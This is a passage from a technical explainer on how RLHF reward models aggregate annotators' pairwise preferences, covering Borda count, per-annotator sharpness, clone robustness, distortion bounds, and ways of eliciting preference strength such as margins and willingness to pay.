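Ana then picks P over Q 99% of the time. Ben and Chi, who prefer Q by only 10 points, pick Q 62% of the time. Averaged over the three of them, P beats Q with probability 0.58, P beats R with 0.57 and R beats Q with 0.62. The Borda order is now P, R, Q, the same as the order of the raw means, because how often people make each choice reflects the strength of their preferences, even though no individual label records it.

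How much intensity survives depends on how noisy the choices are. Dividing by 20 is the same as giving everyone a sharpness of 0.05 per point. The scores are the same in every row of this table, which gives each response's average chance of beating the other two:

| Sharpness β | P | Q | R | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.52 | P |
| 0.2 | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.58 | R |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.63 | 0.54 | Q |

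At low sharpness, the logistic function is nearly linear over most of these gaps, so the probability of choosing the higher-scored response rises above one half roughly in proportion to the gap in scores. At high sharpness, even a mild preference becomes a near-certain choice, and Ben's and Chi's labels count as much as Ana's. Labels from more careful annotators can therefore contain less information about how strong their preferences are.

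Using these frequencies requires many labels on the same pair. Whitfill and Slocum (2025) point out in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that preference datasets typically have only one. A single label can't show whether the annotator would have chosen differently another time. A reward model avoids this problem by generalizing across similar responses. Dong and colleagues analyse how this depends on the model's internal representation. Responses with the same representation must get the same reward, so the model in effect learns from their average win rate.

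A finer representation preserves more of the real differences between responses, but it pools fewer comparisons and reveals more majority cycles that no reward can fit. On datasets of joke ratings, sushi rankings and chatbot answers, Dong and colleagues found that the combined loss was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail. Pooling also mixes labels from different annotators. If 60% of the labels in a group of similar pairs favor the longer answer, everyone may lean slightly that way, or the annotators may be firmly divided.

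Even when developers can measure how often people prefer one response to another, that frequency can also be a poor guide to how much the difference matters. Whitfill and Slocum compare fixing an obvious spelling mistake with replacing dangerous medical advice. Nearly everyone would choose the better response in both cases, so the Bradley-Terry model would assign both improvements about the same reward gap.

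### How the choice of comparisons changes the result

A response's Borda count depends on which other responses it is compared with. In the table with X, Y and Z, removing Z would make X the winner by 60% to 40%, even though Z had the lowest average value. WMT's z-scored rankings had a similar weakness, since removing one translation system could reorder the others.

Language models make this problem worse because they often produce several versions of one answer. If we add three paraphrases of Q to the example of noisy annotators with a sharpness of 0.05, and everyone scores them exactly as they score Q, R overtakes P even though nobody's scores for the original answers have changed. This happens because R beats Q a little more often than P does, and that advantage now counts four times. R's average win rate rises from 0.525 to 0.581, while P's rises only from 0.575 to 0.579.

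*Clone-Robust AI Alignment* proposes a requirement that would rule this out. When a near-copy of a response is added, the two should get almost the same reward, and all other rewards should barely change. The paper proves that the standard regularized Bradley-Terry fit doesn't meet this requirement. It proposes multiplying each pair's loss by the weights of the two responses. A response's weight is the share of the space of possible responses that lies closer to it than to any other response in the data. Four versions of Q would then split roughly the weight that Q had alone.

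The researchers had GPT-4o mini write descriptions of Paris and simulate three types of annotator, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. With the original descriptions, the standard reward model gave romance the highest average reward. After the researchers added near-copies, it gave art the highest. The weighted version gave each topic about the same reward on both datasets. The researchers built this example to show that the failure can happen and don't claim to know how common it is. The remedy also depends on how developers measure the distance between answers, because two answers that differ only by the word "not" can look like near-copies.

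### How far average utility can fall

Comparisons can't always identify the response with the highest average value. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this with two responses, A and B. Suppose half the annotators value B at 3 more than A and half value it at 1 less, so B is better by 1 on average. If instead half value B at 1 more and half at 3 less, A is better by 1. If each annotator always picks the response they value more, the labels split evenly in both cases. Noise in annotators' choices doesn't fully solve this problem. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* proves that when two annotators choose according to the Bradley-Terry model, any method's estimate of their average reward can be wrong by an arbitrarily large amount, even with unlimited data.

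Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, ask how much keeping only the rankings can reduce average utility. They give every person a utility between 0 and 1 for each response and assume that everyone's choices respond equally sharply to differences in utility, with sharpness β. A method's *distortion* is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility the method delivers. A distortion of 2 means that the method may deliver only half of the best achievable average utility.

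With one comparison per person and many responses, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β / 2) · (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

For large β this is about β/2. Without a KL penalty, training on a pooled reward simply picks the Borda winner, and Gölz and colleagues prove that its distortion is at most the square of the same expression:

| β | Chance of choosing the better response when utilities differ by 1 | Lowest distortion any method can guarantee | Upper bound for Borda count |
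|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

For large β, Borda's true worst case lies somewhere between about β and the bound in the last column.

The proof of the lower limit uses a minority with strong preferences. For example, when β is 5, 20% of people might give one special response a utility of 1 and every other response 0, while the other 80% give the special response 0 and every other response 0.1. The special response has an average utility of 0.20 and each of the others 0.08, but choices between any two responses split almost exactly 50–50. If the shares were adjusted slightly to make the splits exact, no amount of data would help a method find the special response.

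These are worst cases and don't predict the loss on a typical dataset. They also depend on the assumption that one person's utility of 1 is worth as much as another's. Developers would need to defend that assumption before treating the average as their goal.

If a dataset records who gave each label, and each person makes at least two comparisons, a method can look for patterns within one person's answers. Halpern and colleagues report that, under some assumptions about how preferences relate to the features of responses, two comparisons per annotator are enough to recover the whole mix of preferences in the population. This is impossible when a dataset omits annotator identities, and Borda count does not use them even when they are available.

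The KL penalty can make matters much worse when the responses that annotators compared differ from those the policy is likely to write. Take three responses, a β of 10, and data in which almost every comparison involves C:

| | Utility of A | Utility of B | Utility of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 999 people in 1,000 | 0.1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 person in 1,000 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Both A and B nearly always lose to C. But the one person who loves B picks it over C every time, which gives B a better record than A and so a higher reward. If the starting model almost never writes C, a tight penalty keeps the policy from learning to write it often. The policy learns to write B instead of A, even though B's average utility is a hundredth of A's. More generally, Gölz and colleagues prove that this kind of mismatch can make the distortion grow exponentially with β.

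They also show that *Nash learning from human feedback* achieves the lowest possible guarantee, with or without the penalty. This method skips the reward and trains a policy whose responses win at least half the time, on average, against those of any rival policy within the same KL limit. It still learns only from choices, so its guarantee can't be lower than about β/2.

### When one person's rankings are not enough

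All of these losses come from combining people. Whitfill and Slocum prove that rankings can be insufficient even when there is only one preference to satisfy. They have a single developer's preference in mind and say explicitly that they are not aggregating across people. Their theorem has four premises:

- The developer has a consistent preference between whole models. Under standard axioms, this amounts to adding up a value r(x, y) for each response y to each prompt x, weighted by how likely the model is to write it.
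- The data consist of any number of comparisons, each between two responses to the same prompt. Every label correctly reports which response the developer prefers, and nothing more.
- The training method has to choose from a limited set of models, which may not include one that is best on every prompt.
- The method succeeds only if it picks the best available model for every possible preference and every such set.

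No method that uses only rankings can pick the right model for every developer. Suppose there are only two models to choose from, and they differ on two prompts. One model gives the better medical answer and the other writes the better poem. A developer who cares more about medicine and a developer who cares more about poetry would label every pair of responses identically. The method therefore receives the same data from both and picks the same model, which is the wrong one for one of them.

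The third premise matters most in practice, because a model that was best on every prompt would satisfy both developers. Whitfill and Slocum give some evidence that training involves trade-offs. They followed 100 held-out examples through a run of direct preference optimization, and 27% ended with a higher loss than at the start, even though the overall loss fell. The second premise is open to challenge, because the frequencies of noisy labels would reveal something about how strong the preferences are. Whitfill and Slocum reply that the frequencies would be nearly equal for the spelling mistake and the medical advice, despite the difference in importance. They propose asking annotators how much an improvement would be worth in money.

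Reweighting annotators can't supply the missing information, because it concerns one person's priorities across prompts. If the developer had given scores, z-scoring would have divided the medical gap and the poetry gap by the same number, preserving their ratio. Keeping only the rankings discards that ratio, and multiplying all of a person's reward gaps by a fitted sharpness would not restore it.

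## Giving each annotator a temperature

The standard loss for comparisons treats every annotator as equally sharp, so the same difference in quality looks like a wider reward gap in careful annotators' labels than in hurried ones'. Developers can correct for this by keeping one shared reward and fitting each annotator a sharpness, βᵢ:

P(annotator i picks A over B) = σ(βᵢ · Δ), where Δ = r(A) − r(B)

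If careful annotators with β = 1 pick A 88% of the time and hurried ones with β = 0.5 pick it 73% of the time, both results now imply the same gap of 2. Sharpness is the inverse of temperature, so an annotator with a high temperature chooses almost at random. Sharpness has roughly the same role for comparisons as the slope in Raj's model has for ratings.

### How sharpness changes a label's push

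The loss is the usual one for binary labels, with βΔ in place of Δ. Its slope with respect to βΔ is σ(βΔ) − y, where y is 1 for a choice of A and 0 for a choice of B. Since βΔ changes β times as fast as Δ does, the label pushes the reward gap by

β(y − σ(βΔ))

The β in front makes a sharp annotator's label push harder, and the β inside the logistic function changes how soon the push fades:

| | β = 0.5 | β = 2 |
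|---|---|---|
| Label for A, at Δ = 0 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| Label for A, at Δ = 2 | 0.13 | 0.04 |
| Label for B, at Δ = 2 | −0.37 | −1.96 |

An annotator with β = 2 counts four times as much as one with β = 0.5 when Δ is near 0. Once the model favors A by 2 points, another vote for A from the β = 2 annotator has almost no effect, because the model already gives that vote a high probability. A vote for B from the same annotator is improbable under the model, and it has more than five times the effect of a vote for B from the β = 0.5 annotator.

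If the annotators share one reward and developers know everyone's β, these are the right weights for estimating that reward. In practice, developers have to estimate β too, usually from the same labels.

### What the labels can't settle

Because only the product of β and the reward gap affects the predicted choices, developers have to fix the scale of β with a constraint, such as requiring the β values to average 1 or setting one annotator's β to 1. *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2024) fits a separate β for each group of annotators on each topic, and sets β to 1 for every group on the first topic. This constraint is stronger than needed to fix the scale, because it also assumes that all the groups are equally sharp on that topic.

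Comparing two annotators' sharpness also requires some overlap in what they judged. Otherwise, one annotator might choose more consistently because they are sharper or because the responses they saw differed more.

A harder problem remains even when everyone judges the same pairs. Suppose annotator i cares cᵢ times as much as a typical person about every difference in reward, and nᵢ measures how noisy their choices are. Then

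βᵢ = cᵢ / nᵢ

An annotator who cares twice as much as usual gets β = 2, and so does one who cares the usual amount but is half as noisy. Asking them the same questions again wouldn't distinguish them, because both would be equally consistent. *Low-Rank Contextual Reinforcement Learning from Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2024) treats β · r as a special case of a personalized reward, which shows that the same values can come from annotators who share one reward but differ in reliability, or from annotators whose rewards differ in size.

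An annotator's β mixes how few errors they make with how much they have at stake. Developers who are estimating a shared quality want to give more weight to people who make fewer errors. When they are aggregating preferences, they may want to give more weight to people with more at stake, but being careful is a poor reason for having more say over other people's answers.

### Two opposite failures

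Ana, Ben and Chi show what can happen when developers fit β to people who want different things. Ana ranks the three responses P, R, Q, while Ben and Chi rank them Q, R, P. In this example, β can't go below zero.

The fit maximizes the log-likelihood, which is the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gives to the recorded choices. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Guessing scores −0.69 nats per choice, and a perfect prediction scores zero. The table shows how much each option gains over guessing per round, where a round means that each annotator makes all three comparisons once:

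| Choices | Gain from following Ana | Gain from following Ben and Chi | β set to zero | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error-free | 2.08 | 4.16 | Ana | Q |
| Noisy, with probability σ(score gap / 20) | 1.39 | 0.10 | Ben and Chi | P |

When nobody makes errors, a reward that ranks Q first can predict all six of Ben's and Chi's choices. Ana's three choices all contradict it, and any positive β would make them less likely than coin flips, so her best-fitting β is zero and her labels, a third of the total, get no weight. The plain Bradley-Terry model also ranks Q first, but there Ana's labels keep the reward gap between Q and P below 1. Without them, only a penalty on large rewards limits the gap, and a policy trained on this reward would favor Q much more heavily.

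When choices are noisy, the result reverses. Ana's preferences are strong enough that her choices are easy to predict from her scores, but Ben's and Chi's are so mild that even a perfect model of their choices would do little better than guessing. The best fit therefore bases the reward entirely on Ana's preferences and treats Ben's and Chi's labels as noise.

It would take 28 annotators with Ben's scores to outweigh her. Under the plain Bradley-Terry model with the same noisy choices, four would be enough for P to lose its lead. The annotators' scores are the same in both rows of the table, and none of the annotators is mistaken. The method disregards the minority's preference in one case and the majority's in the other because it can represent disagreement only as noise.

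The outcome can also depend on where the fit starts. Suppose Ana disagrees with ten annotators like Ben, whose choices are noisy. A reward that agrees with Ana still gives the highest likelihood. But a common procedure starts with equal β values, fits the reward, updates each β, and repeats. The first reward it fits ranks Q above P, so the first update sets Ana's β to zero, where it stays. Two developers who start from different β values could therefore fit the same model to the same labels and ignore different annotators.

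### When β can be negative

Some methods allow β to fall below zero, which means the annotator tends to choose the response with the lower reward. At Δ = 0 and β = −1, a label for A pushes the gap by −0.5, so it counts as a vote for B. If choices were error-free, Ana would get a negative β, and her three votes would count as three more for Ben's and Chi's ranking.

That helps if she misread the form and clicked the worse response each time. If she disagrees, it is worse than ignoring her, because every label she adds moves the reward further from what she wants.

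Negative values also make the reward's direction ambiguous. Reversing the sign of every reward and every β changes no prediction, so the labels can't be used to tell whether Ana is the contrarian or the other two are. Developers have to choose a convention, and their choice can determine the winner. With noisy choices, requiring the average β to be positive makes P win, because Ana's large β outweighs the small negative values for Ben and Chi. Requiring most annotators to have a positive β makes Q beat P.

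### Origins in crowdsourced ranking

Researchers faced careless and contrary annotators in crowdsourcing before RLHF for language models existed. Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, introduced Crowd-BT, which gives annotator i a probability ηᵢ of agreeing with the true order:

P(A over B) = ηᵢ · σ(Δ) + (1 − ηᵢ) · σ(−Δ)

Crowd-BT's η differs from a temperature on easy pairs. An annotator with a positive β almost never errs when the gap is very wide, but one with η = 0.9 gets even the most obvious pair wrong 10% of the time. If A leads by 4 points and an annotator votes for B, the size of the label's gradient with respect to the gap is 0.98 under β = 1 but only 0.12 under η = 0.9, because Crowd-BT treats the vote as a probable mistake.

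At η = 0.5 the annotator's labels have no effect, and below 0.5 Crowd-BT reverses them. Chen and colleagues call the people it reverses malicious or poorly informed. They tested the method by simulating 100 annotators who judged 400 pairs drawn from 100 items, with ten labels on each pair. The table gives the share of item pairs that each method put in the right order:

| Average η of the annotators | Bradley-Terry | Crowd-BT, assuming at first that everyone is perfect | Crowd-BT, starting from five test pairs per annotator |
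|---|---|---|---|
| 0.83 | 0.890 | 0.918 | 0.917 |
| 0.67 | 0.800 | 0.869 | 0.869 |
| 0.50 | 0.542 | 0.849 | 0.850 |
| 0.33 | 0.171 | 0.109 | 0.897 |

In the last row, most annotators are usually wrong. Crowd-BT then treats the wrong people as reliable unless it is given test pairs with known answers. The simulation had one true order, so "wrong" had a clear meaning. Among people with different values, the same procedure would reverse the judgments of whichever side it initially treated as unreliable.

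Chen and colleagues also had 624 real annotators make 12,728 comparisons of which of two texts was harder to read, using documents with known reading levels. With the same regularization, plain Bradley-Terry ordered 68.0% of document pairs correctly, a model that varied each annotator's noise, much as β does, ordered 68.4%, and Crowd-BT ordered 69.6%. Fitting a noise level to each annotator therefore gained only 0.4 percentage points, even though the accepted reading levels made the task favorable for such methods. However, most of the annotators were already good, which left less to correct.

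### Learning one reward from several annotators

Later work on reward learning used β to choose which annotator to ask. In *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers*, Barnett, Freedman and colleagues (2023) found that a noisier annotator is often more informative than the most accurate one, because the rate of an annotator's mistakes shows how large the difference in reward is between two options.

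Statisticians measure how much one label reveals about Δ by its Fisher information, which here is

β² · σ(βΔ) · (1 − σ(βΔ))

If the gap is 2, this is 0.05 for β = 0.5, 0.10 for β = 1, 0.07 for β = 2 and 0.005 for β = 4. It peaks when βΔ is about 2.4, where the annotator picks the better response 92% of the time.

Barnett and colleagues simulated 21 annotators, with β values evenly spaced from 0 to 4, who compared restaurants. They gave their algorithm every β in advance, and for each question it picked the annotator whose answer was expected to reduce its error most. Over 100 questions, it learned the reward more accurately than when it always used the least noisy annotator, always used one with β = 1, or picked at random. It tended to start with less noisy annotators and turn to noisier ones later. All 21 shared one true reward. People's tastes in restaurants differ, but the researchers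 left such differences to future work.

*Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (Freedman, Svegliato and Wray, 2023) added the cost of asking each annotator, so its algorithm also decides when a question is worth that cost. The algorithm outperformed the paper's baselines, but it too treats annotators as noisy sources of information about a single hidden utility.

Even work on diverse annotators often assumes that they all share one reward. In *Reinforcement Learning from Diverse Human Preferences*, Xue, An and colleagues (2023) scripted 100 annotators to judge simulated robots. Some had a β of 1 or 5, and others made no random errors of this kind. They also differed in how often their answers were flipped and how much they favored immediate results. But the researchers computed every preference from the same ground-truth reward. Their method brought performance close to what a perfect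 annotator would give, which shows that it tolerates several kinds of error, but they didn't test it on groups who wanted the robot to move differently.

### Sharpness that varies by topic or person

Giving each person a single β means treating them as equally reliable on law and on jazz. Liu, Shi and Sun instead let each person's β vary by topic. They simulated 20 annotators and five topics, again with one true reward, and selected 1,000 labels. The average error in the reward's parameters was 3.30 when they selected at random, 2.16 when they chose only the annotators well, 1.48 when they chose only the conversations well, and 1.25 when they chose both well.

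They also tested the method on PRISM, with participants in 14 groups and prompts in 22 topics. Each fitted reward picked one response per prompt, and the researchers averaged the scores that participants had given to the picks. These are results for two sizes of batch, meaning the number of labels selected at a time:

| Selection method | Batches of 50 | Batches of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 68.7 | 69.3 |
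| Annotators only | 69.3 | 69.1 |
| Conversations only | 68.4 | 68.4 |
| Both | 69.7 | 69.8 |

Selecting both gained 1.0 point on a 100-point scale with the smaller batches and 0.5 with the larger ones. Selecting annotators alone did slightly worse than random with the larger batches. The experiment tests a way of collecting labels, so it gives little evidence on whether fitted β values improve a reward trained on labels developers already have.

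In *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, Liu, Lu and Sun (2025) predict β from annotators' traits. Their formula adds a coefficient for each trait to a fixed starting term, and this fixed term also sets the unit. The loss has a single minimum if either the reward or the coefficients stay fixed, but it can have several when both vary. They therefore update the two in turn, and their proof that this works assumes that the starting values are close to the true ones.

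They fitted the model to 42,306 PRISM comparisons. Relative to a baseline group, β was 0.28 higher for annotators aged 55 to 64, 0.20 higher for those somewhat familiar with language models, and 0.16 higher for those living in the US. It was only 0.01 higher for those fluent in English, and 0.08 lower for those unsure whether they had used a language model. All the 95% confidence intervals excluded zero.

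The researchers interpret these differences as differences in rationality. But a group also gets a low β if its members are perfectly consistent and want something other than what the shared reward measures. Since personal traits explained little or none of the inconsistency that Ghafouri and colleagues measured, disagreement with the shared reward plausibly explains at least some of the coefficients. The narrow confidence intervals don't rule this out, because they are also calculated on the assumption that everyone has the same reward.

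Using these values in training would give older annotators and Americans more weight than otherwise similar people. A developer might defend that weighting if the annotators were judging arithmetic. On questions of taste or value, it would give some demographic groups more say because their members agree with the pooled result more often.

β can also vary with the task. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) reviews methods that adjust it for the type of feedback, the annotator's expertise or the difficulty of the comparison. The paper itself proposes varying β with the responses being judged, to reduce the influence of labels that a cognitive bias may have affected.

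### Test questions

Developers can estimate sharpness without relying on agreement about contested pairs by mixing in questions with known answers. If the reward gap on these questions is Δ and an annotator gets a fraction q of them right, then

β = log(q / (1 − q)) / Δ

With a gap of 2, an annotator who gets 16 of 20 right has an estimated β of 0.69, and one who gets 18 right has an estimated β of 1.10. Two more correct answers therefore raise an annotator's weight by more than half. Getting all 20 right makes the estimate infinite, so developers would need shrinkage or an upper limit.

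Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, study how a company could use such questions to pay bonuses for careful work. Alongside the temperature model they describe a second one, in which an annotator pays attention with probability θ and otherwise flips a coin:

P(A over B) = θ · p + (1 − θ) / 2

Here p is the probability that an attentive annotator would choose A. The researchers conclude that good test questions have highly certain answers and look like ordinary questions. Under the formula, chance has little effect on the estimate of θ if attentive people agree 95% of the time. If they agree only 60% of the time, even a fully attentive annotator's results look much like coin flips, and an equally precise estimate takes about 100 times as many questions. In experiments with paid annotators, questions that met both criteria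 revealed behavior better than a traditional check that tells people to select a particular answer.

Test questions could prevent both failures for Ana, Ben and Chi. If all three answered factual questions equally well, developers could give them the same β, as in the plain Bradley-Terry model. Ana would then keep her weight in the error-free case, and Ben and Chi would keep theirs in the noisy one.

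The remedy depends on where the answers come from. Chen and colleagues suggest that without an expert, developers could treat a pair as known if more than ten annotators judged it and at least 90% agreed. That is reasonable for factual pairs, but on pairs about tone or politics it would penalize annotators for being in a small minority. An annotator can also be careful about facts but have no settled opinion about tone, so a β estimated on one kind of question may not apply to the other.

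### Mixtures of annotator types

Developers can also drop the shared reward and assume that the population contains several types of people, each with its own reward. If type t makes up a share πₜ of the population, a randomly chosen person picks A over B with probability

Σₜ πₜ · σ(rₜ(A) − rₜ(B))

Annotators don't have to say which type they belong to. The usual fitting method estimates each annotator's probability of belonging to each type, refits every type's reward with those probabilities as weights, and repeats both steps. For example, suppose two types are equally common and an annotator makes three choices. If the first type's reward gives each choice a probability of 0.9 and the second's gives each 0.1, the annotator has a 99.9% probability of belonging to the first type. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) also gives each type its own reward, but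 trains a model to infer a new person's reward from a few of their comparisons.

A mixture model with two annotator types could predict all nine error-free choices by Ana, Ben and Chi without treating anyone as noisy or contrary. But recovering the types takes more information than fitting one reward. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) reports a result by Qin and colleagues that binary comparisons alone can't identify hidden types, and that annotators need to rank at least three responses.

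For example, suppose half the population ranks three responses A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A. Every pair splits 50–50, as it would if everyone were guessing. Full rankings would distinguish these cases, because B would always come second, whereas guessing would put it second only a third of the time. Halpern and colleagues report a more hopeful result, but it requires knowing who made each choice.

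Even a successful mixture gives developers several rewards, each with a unit set by how noisy that type's choices are. With the noisy choices used earlier, Ana's reward would place P 4.5 points above Q, while Ben's and Chi's would each place it 0.5 below. Averaging the three rewards would put P ahead by 1.17, the same as averaging their raw scores and dividing by 20. Whether Ana should have that much influence depends on whether she is more consistent because she cares more or because she is more careful. Developers can't tell which from the mixture either.

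## Asking annotators how strongly they prefer

The obvious way to find out how much Ana cares is to ask her. Developers have three ways of asking, and a fourth that infers the answer from how long she took to choose:

| Instrument | What the annotator supplies | What would make two people's units equal |
|---|---|---|
| Graded comparison | "Slightly better", "better" or "much better" | Both start saying "much better" at the same difference in benefit |
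| Rating difference | Two scores, one subtracted from the other | Both add a point for the same difference in benefit, and neither runs out of scale |
| Willingness to pay | The most they would pay to get the better response | A dollar is worth the same to both, and both answer as if they had to pay |
| Response time | Nothing extra | Both read and decide at the same speed, and a weak preference slows both equally |

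Benefit here means how much better off a response leaves the person, which nobody can observe directly.

Graded comparisons and rating differences give similar results. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, 93.4% of strong preferences came with a helpfulness gap of 3 or 4 points, and 58.0% of slight ones with a gap of 1 point. But the same annotators gave both, so someone who exaggerates on one probably exaggerates on the other. The two are also not fully interchangeable, since in early experiments Wang and colleagues got weaker Bradley-Terry models from preferences derived from ratings than from preferences annotators stated directly.

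Even if every annotator read at the same speed, response time would show how easy a choice was, but not how much it mattered.

### Margins and multipliers

Meta's annotators for Llama 2 marked the better response as significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better (which also covered "unsure"). The reward model's loss subtracted a margin from the gap between the two responses' rewards, with larger margins for stronger preferences. *Llama 2* (2023) compares two sets of margins, one ranging from 0 to 1 and the other from 0 to 3. Margins made the reward model more accurate on pairs with a clear difference, and the larger margins helped more. Margins also pushed rewards towards two extremes, which would affect a policy partly as a weaker KL penalty would.

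*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) removed the margin, reporting that its benefit diminished as the data grew. For some prompts, annotators also edited the chosen response to improve it, which produced three ranked responses: edited, chosen and rejected.

A margin also has to be on a scale that suits the rest of the data. *UltraFeedback* (2023) describes a reward model trained on several datasets with different score scales. Its developers calculated margins from score differences and rescaled them to between 0 and 1, because mismatched scales could make training unstable. This normalizes by dataset, so it still treats two annotators within one dataset as sharing a scale.

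Qin, Feng and Yang (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance*, had GPT-4 sort pairs from Anthropic's data into four levels of preference strength, much like Llama 2's. Because one model rated every pair, the experiment avoids the problem of comparing people. Even so, training with margins based on those levels raised accuracy by only about a point, from 60.8% to 61.7% on Anthropic's test set and from 64.3% to 65.6% on the pairs GPT-4 had labeled.

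Wang and colleagues compared subtracting the strength with multiplying the loss by it, using 1 for slightly better, 2 for better and 3 for much better. These are the reward models' RewardBench scores:

| Loss | Trained from scratch | Started from a regression model |
|---|---|---|
| Plain Bradley-Terry | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| Strength subtracted | 91.5 | 93.0 |
| Loss multiplied by strength | 92.7 | 93.7 |

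Multiplying did best in both columns. Wang and colleagues point out that multiplying, unlike subtracting, doesn't require the reward gap to be at least as large as the margin. The advantage nearly vanished when they used the same three losses to train policies by direct preference optimization. Scores on Arena Hard, an automated test of chat quality, were 52.8, 52.6 and 52.9, each with an uncertainty of almost 3 points.

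In *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026) found that fixed margins helped a model with 8 billion parameters but not one with 1 billion. They trained on HelpSteer3, a successor to HelpSteer2, and used a reward model as the judge. Against ordinary direct preference optimization on 800 prompts, the policy trained with fixed margins won 54.8% of the time with the larger model and 50.6% with the smaller. Their own method, which also learns a scale for each prompt and corrects for length, won 65.3% with the larger model, and 56.6% without the learned scale. Annotators who judge the same prompt share the same scale.

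### Learning what the words mean

All of these losses require someone to assign a number to labels such as "much better." Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) object in *Beyond Binary Preferences* that such numbers aren't based on a model of how people choose a label, and that developers have to tune them again whenever the levels change.

They make the same objection to soft labels, which turn each strength into a probability. If four levels are given probabilities of 0.95, 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65, training stops pushing the reward gap Δ when σ(Δ) equals the given probability, which happens at gaps of 2.9, 1.7, 1.1 and 0.6. Whoever chose the probabilities therefore also chose these gaps, even if they were thinking only about probabilities.

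Afsharrad and colleagues learn the boundaries between levels from the data instead. Their method is ordinal regression, a standard way to model ordered categories:

P(annotator marks level k or stronger) = σ(Δ − ζₖ)

Here Δ is the reward gap and ζₖ is the threshold where level k begins. Suppose "slightly better" begins at 0, "better" at 1 and "much better" at 2.5. If A's reward is 2 higher than B's, the model predicts that 38% of labels will be "A much better", 35% "A better" and 15% "A slightly better", with the other 12% favoring B. Training adjusts the thresholds along with the reward. The resulting reward models matched or beat the hand-tuned methods and predicted the stated strength to within one level on about 85% of held-out pairs.

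The method uses one set of thresholds for everybody. An obvious extension is to fit thresholds for each annotator, much as sharpness can be fitted. Suppose annotator i cares cᵢ times as much as a typical person, has noise nᵢ, and says "much better" when the benefit to them passes tᵢ. Then

P(annotator i says "much better") = σ((cᵢ · Δ − tᵢ) / nᵢ)

Doubling cᵢ, tᵢ and nᵢ together doesn't change the predicted labels. So if we learn from the labels that one annotator says "much better" at a reward gap of 1 while others wait until 2, we still can't tell whether that person cares twice as much or needs only half as strong a preference to say it. Personal thresholds would put everyone's words on the scale of the shared reward, which is useful for estimating a shared quality, but they wouldn't measure how much each annotator cares.

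### Asking for a price

Whitfill and Slocum proved that one person's rankings can be insufficient for choosing between models, and they propose measuring the strength of preferences in money. Their dataset, CardinalPrefs, contains over 25,000 judgments from five annotators on responses from Anthropic's data and Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. Annotators picked the better response and stated the most they would pay to get it instead of the worse one. They reported that this took about 6–10% longer than only picking the better response.

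Some of the amounts look sensible. When a prompt asked for common data structures, one model gave a full list and the other returned "#NAME?", a spreadsheet error. The stated value of the better answer was 6.34. The stated value was 0.13 when both answers adequately explained the term "nuclear family".

Training then becomes a regression on the stated amount w:

loss = (Δ − w)²

The fitted gap between A and B is the mean of the amounts annotators give, so, as with averaged ratings, there is no fixed limit on how far one annotator can move it. If one annotator would pay $30 for A and five would each pay $5 for B, the fitted gap favors A by 83 cents.

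Whitfill and Slocum applied the same idea to direct preference optimization and compared it with the ordinary version, which uses only the choices. On held-out pairs, their version's squared error in predicting stated amounts was 55.92% lower. This is good evidence that the amounts are related to something in the responses, since pure noise would be unpredictable. However, the comparison favored their version, because only it had trained on amounts.

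In a stronger test, annotators compared two whole models that differed on only three prompts, few enough for a person to weigh together. Training on amounts favored the annotator's preferred model in 90.3% of 401 cases, compared with 83.3% for training on choices. The methods disagreed in 48 cases. The reported percentages imply that annotators were indifferent in 12 of those, and that training on amounts favored the annotator's preferred model in 32 of the other 36. So the amounts do carry information about which prompts matter more. The paper describes checking the result against the labeler's own preference, which would work even if dollar amounts weren't comparable between people.

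In a simulation, a reward model gave one method the exact reward gap between two responses and told the other only which response scored higher. The method that received the gaps ended with 50% more reward, and it did better after 2,000 training steps than the other did after 14,000. This shows how much preference strengths can help when they are accurate and come from a single source.

The results with real annotators were more mixed:

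| Measure | Trained on choices | Trained on amounts |
|---|---|---|
| Favors the preferred response | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| The same, weighted by stated amount | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| The same, weighted by importance (judged by Claude 3.7 Sonnet) | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Pairs that differ in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Pairs that differ in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on Arena-Hard | 3.8% | 5.9% |

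Training on amounts barely changed how many pairs the model got right overall, but accuracy rose on substance and fell on style, which is the shift Whitfill and Slocum wanted. The two methods scored within half a point of each other on general tests of knowledge and reasoning.

The size of the gain depends heavily on the KL penalty, which is 0.1 in the table. At 0.01, training on amounts got 65.0% of pairs right and the other method got 50.0%. At 0.25, both got 34.0%, which is worse than guessing. The researchers tested statistical significance only in the three-prompt experiment, so the smaller differences in the table could be due to chance.

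### Whether a dollar is the same for everyone

Whitfill and Slocum say that money "offers a natural calibration across labelers". They then divide each annotator's amounts by that annotator's standard deviation. This is the second half of z-scoring, and it would be unnecessary if the dollars were already comparable. (They don't subtract the mean, and rightly so, since that would turn a small payment for A into a preference for B.)

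They assume that an extra dollar is worth the same to a person however much money that person has. For payments of a few dollars this is reasonable, and it makes one annotator's $5 worth five times the same annotator's $1. It says nothing about whether a student's dollar is worth the same as a surgeon's. Write g for the benefit of an improvement to a typical person, cᵢ for how much annotator i has at stake relative to that person, and μᵢ for how much a dollar matters to them. Then

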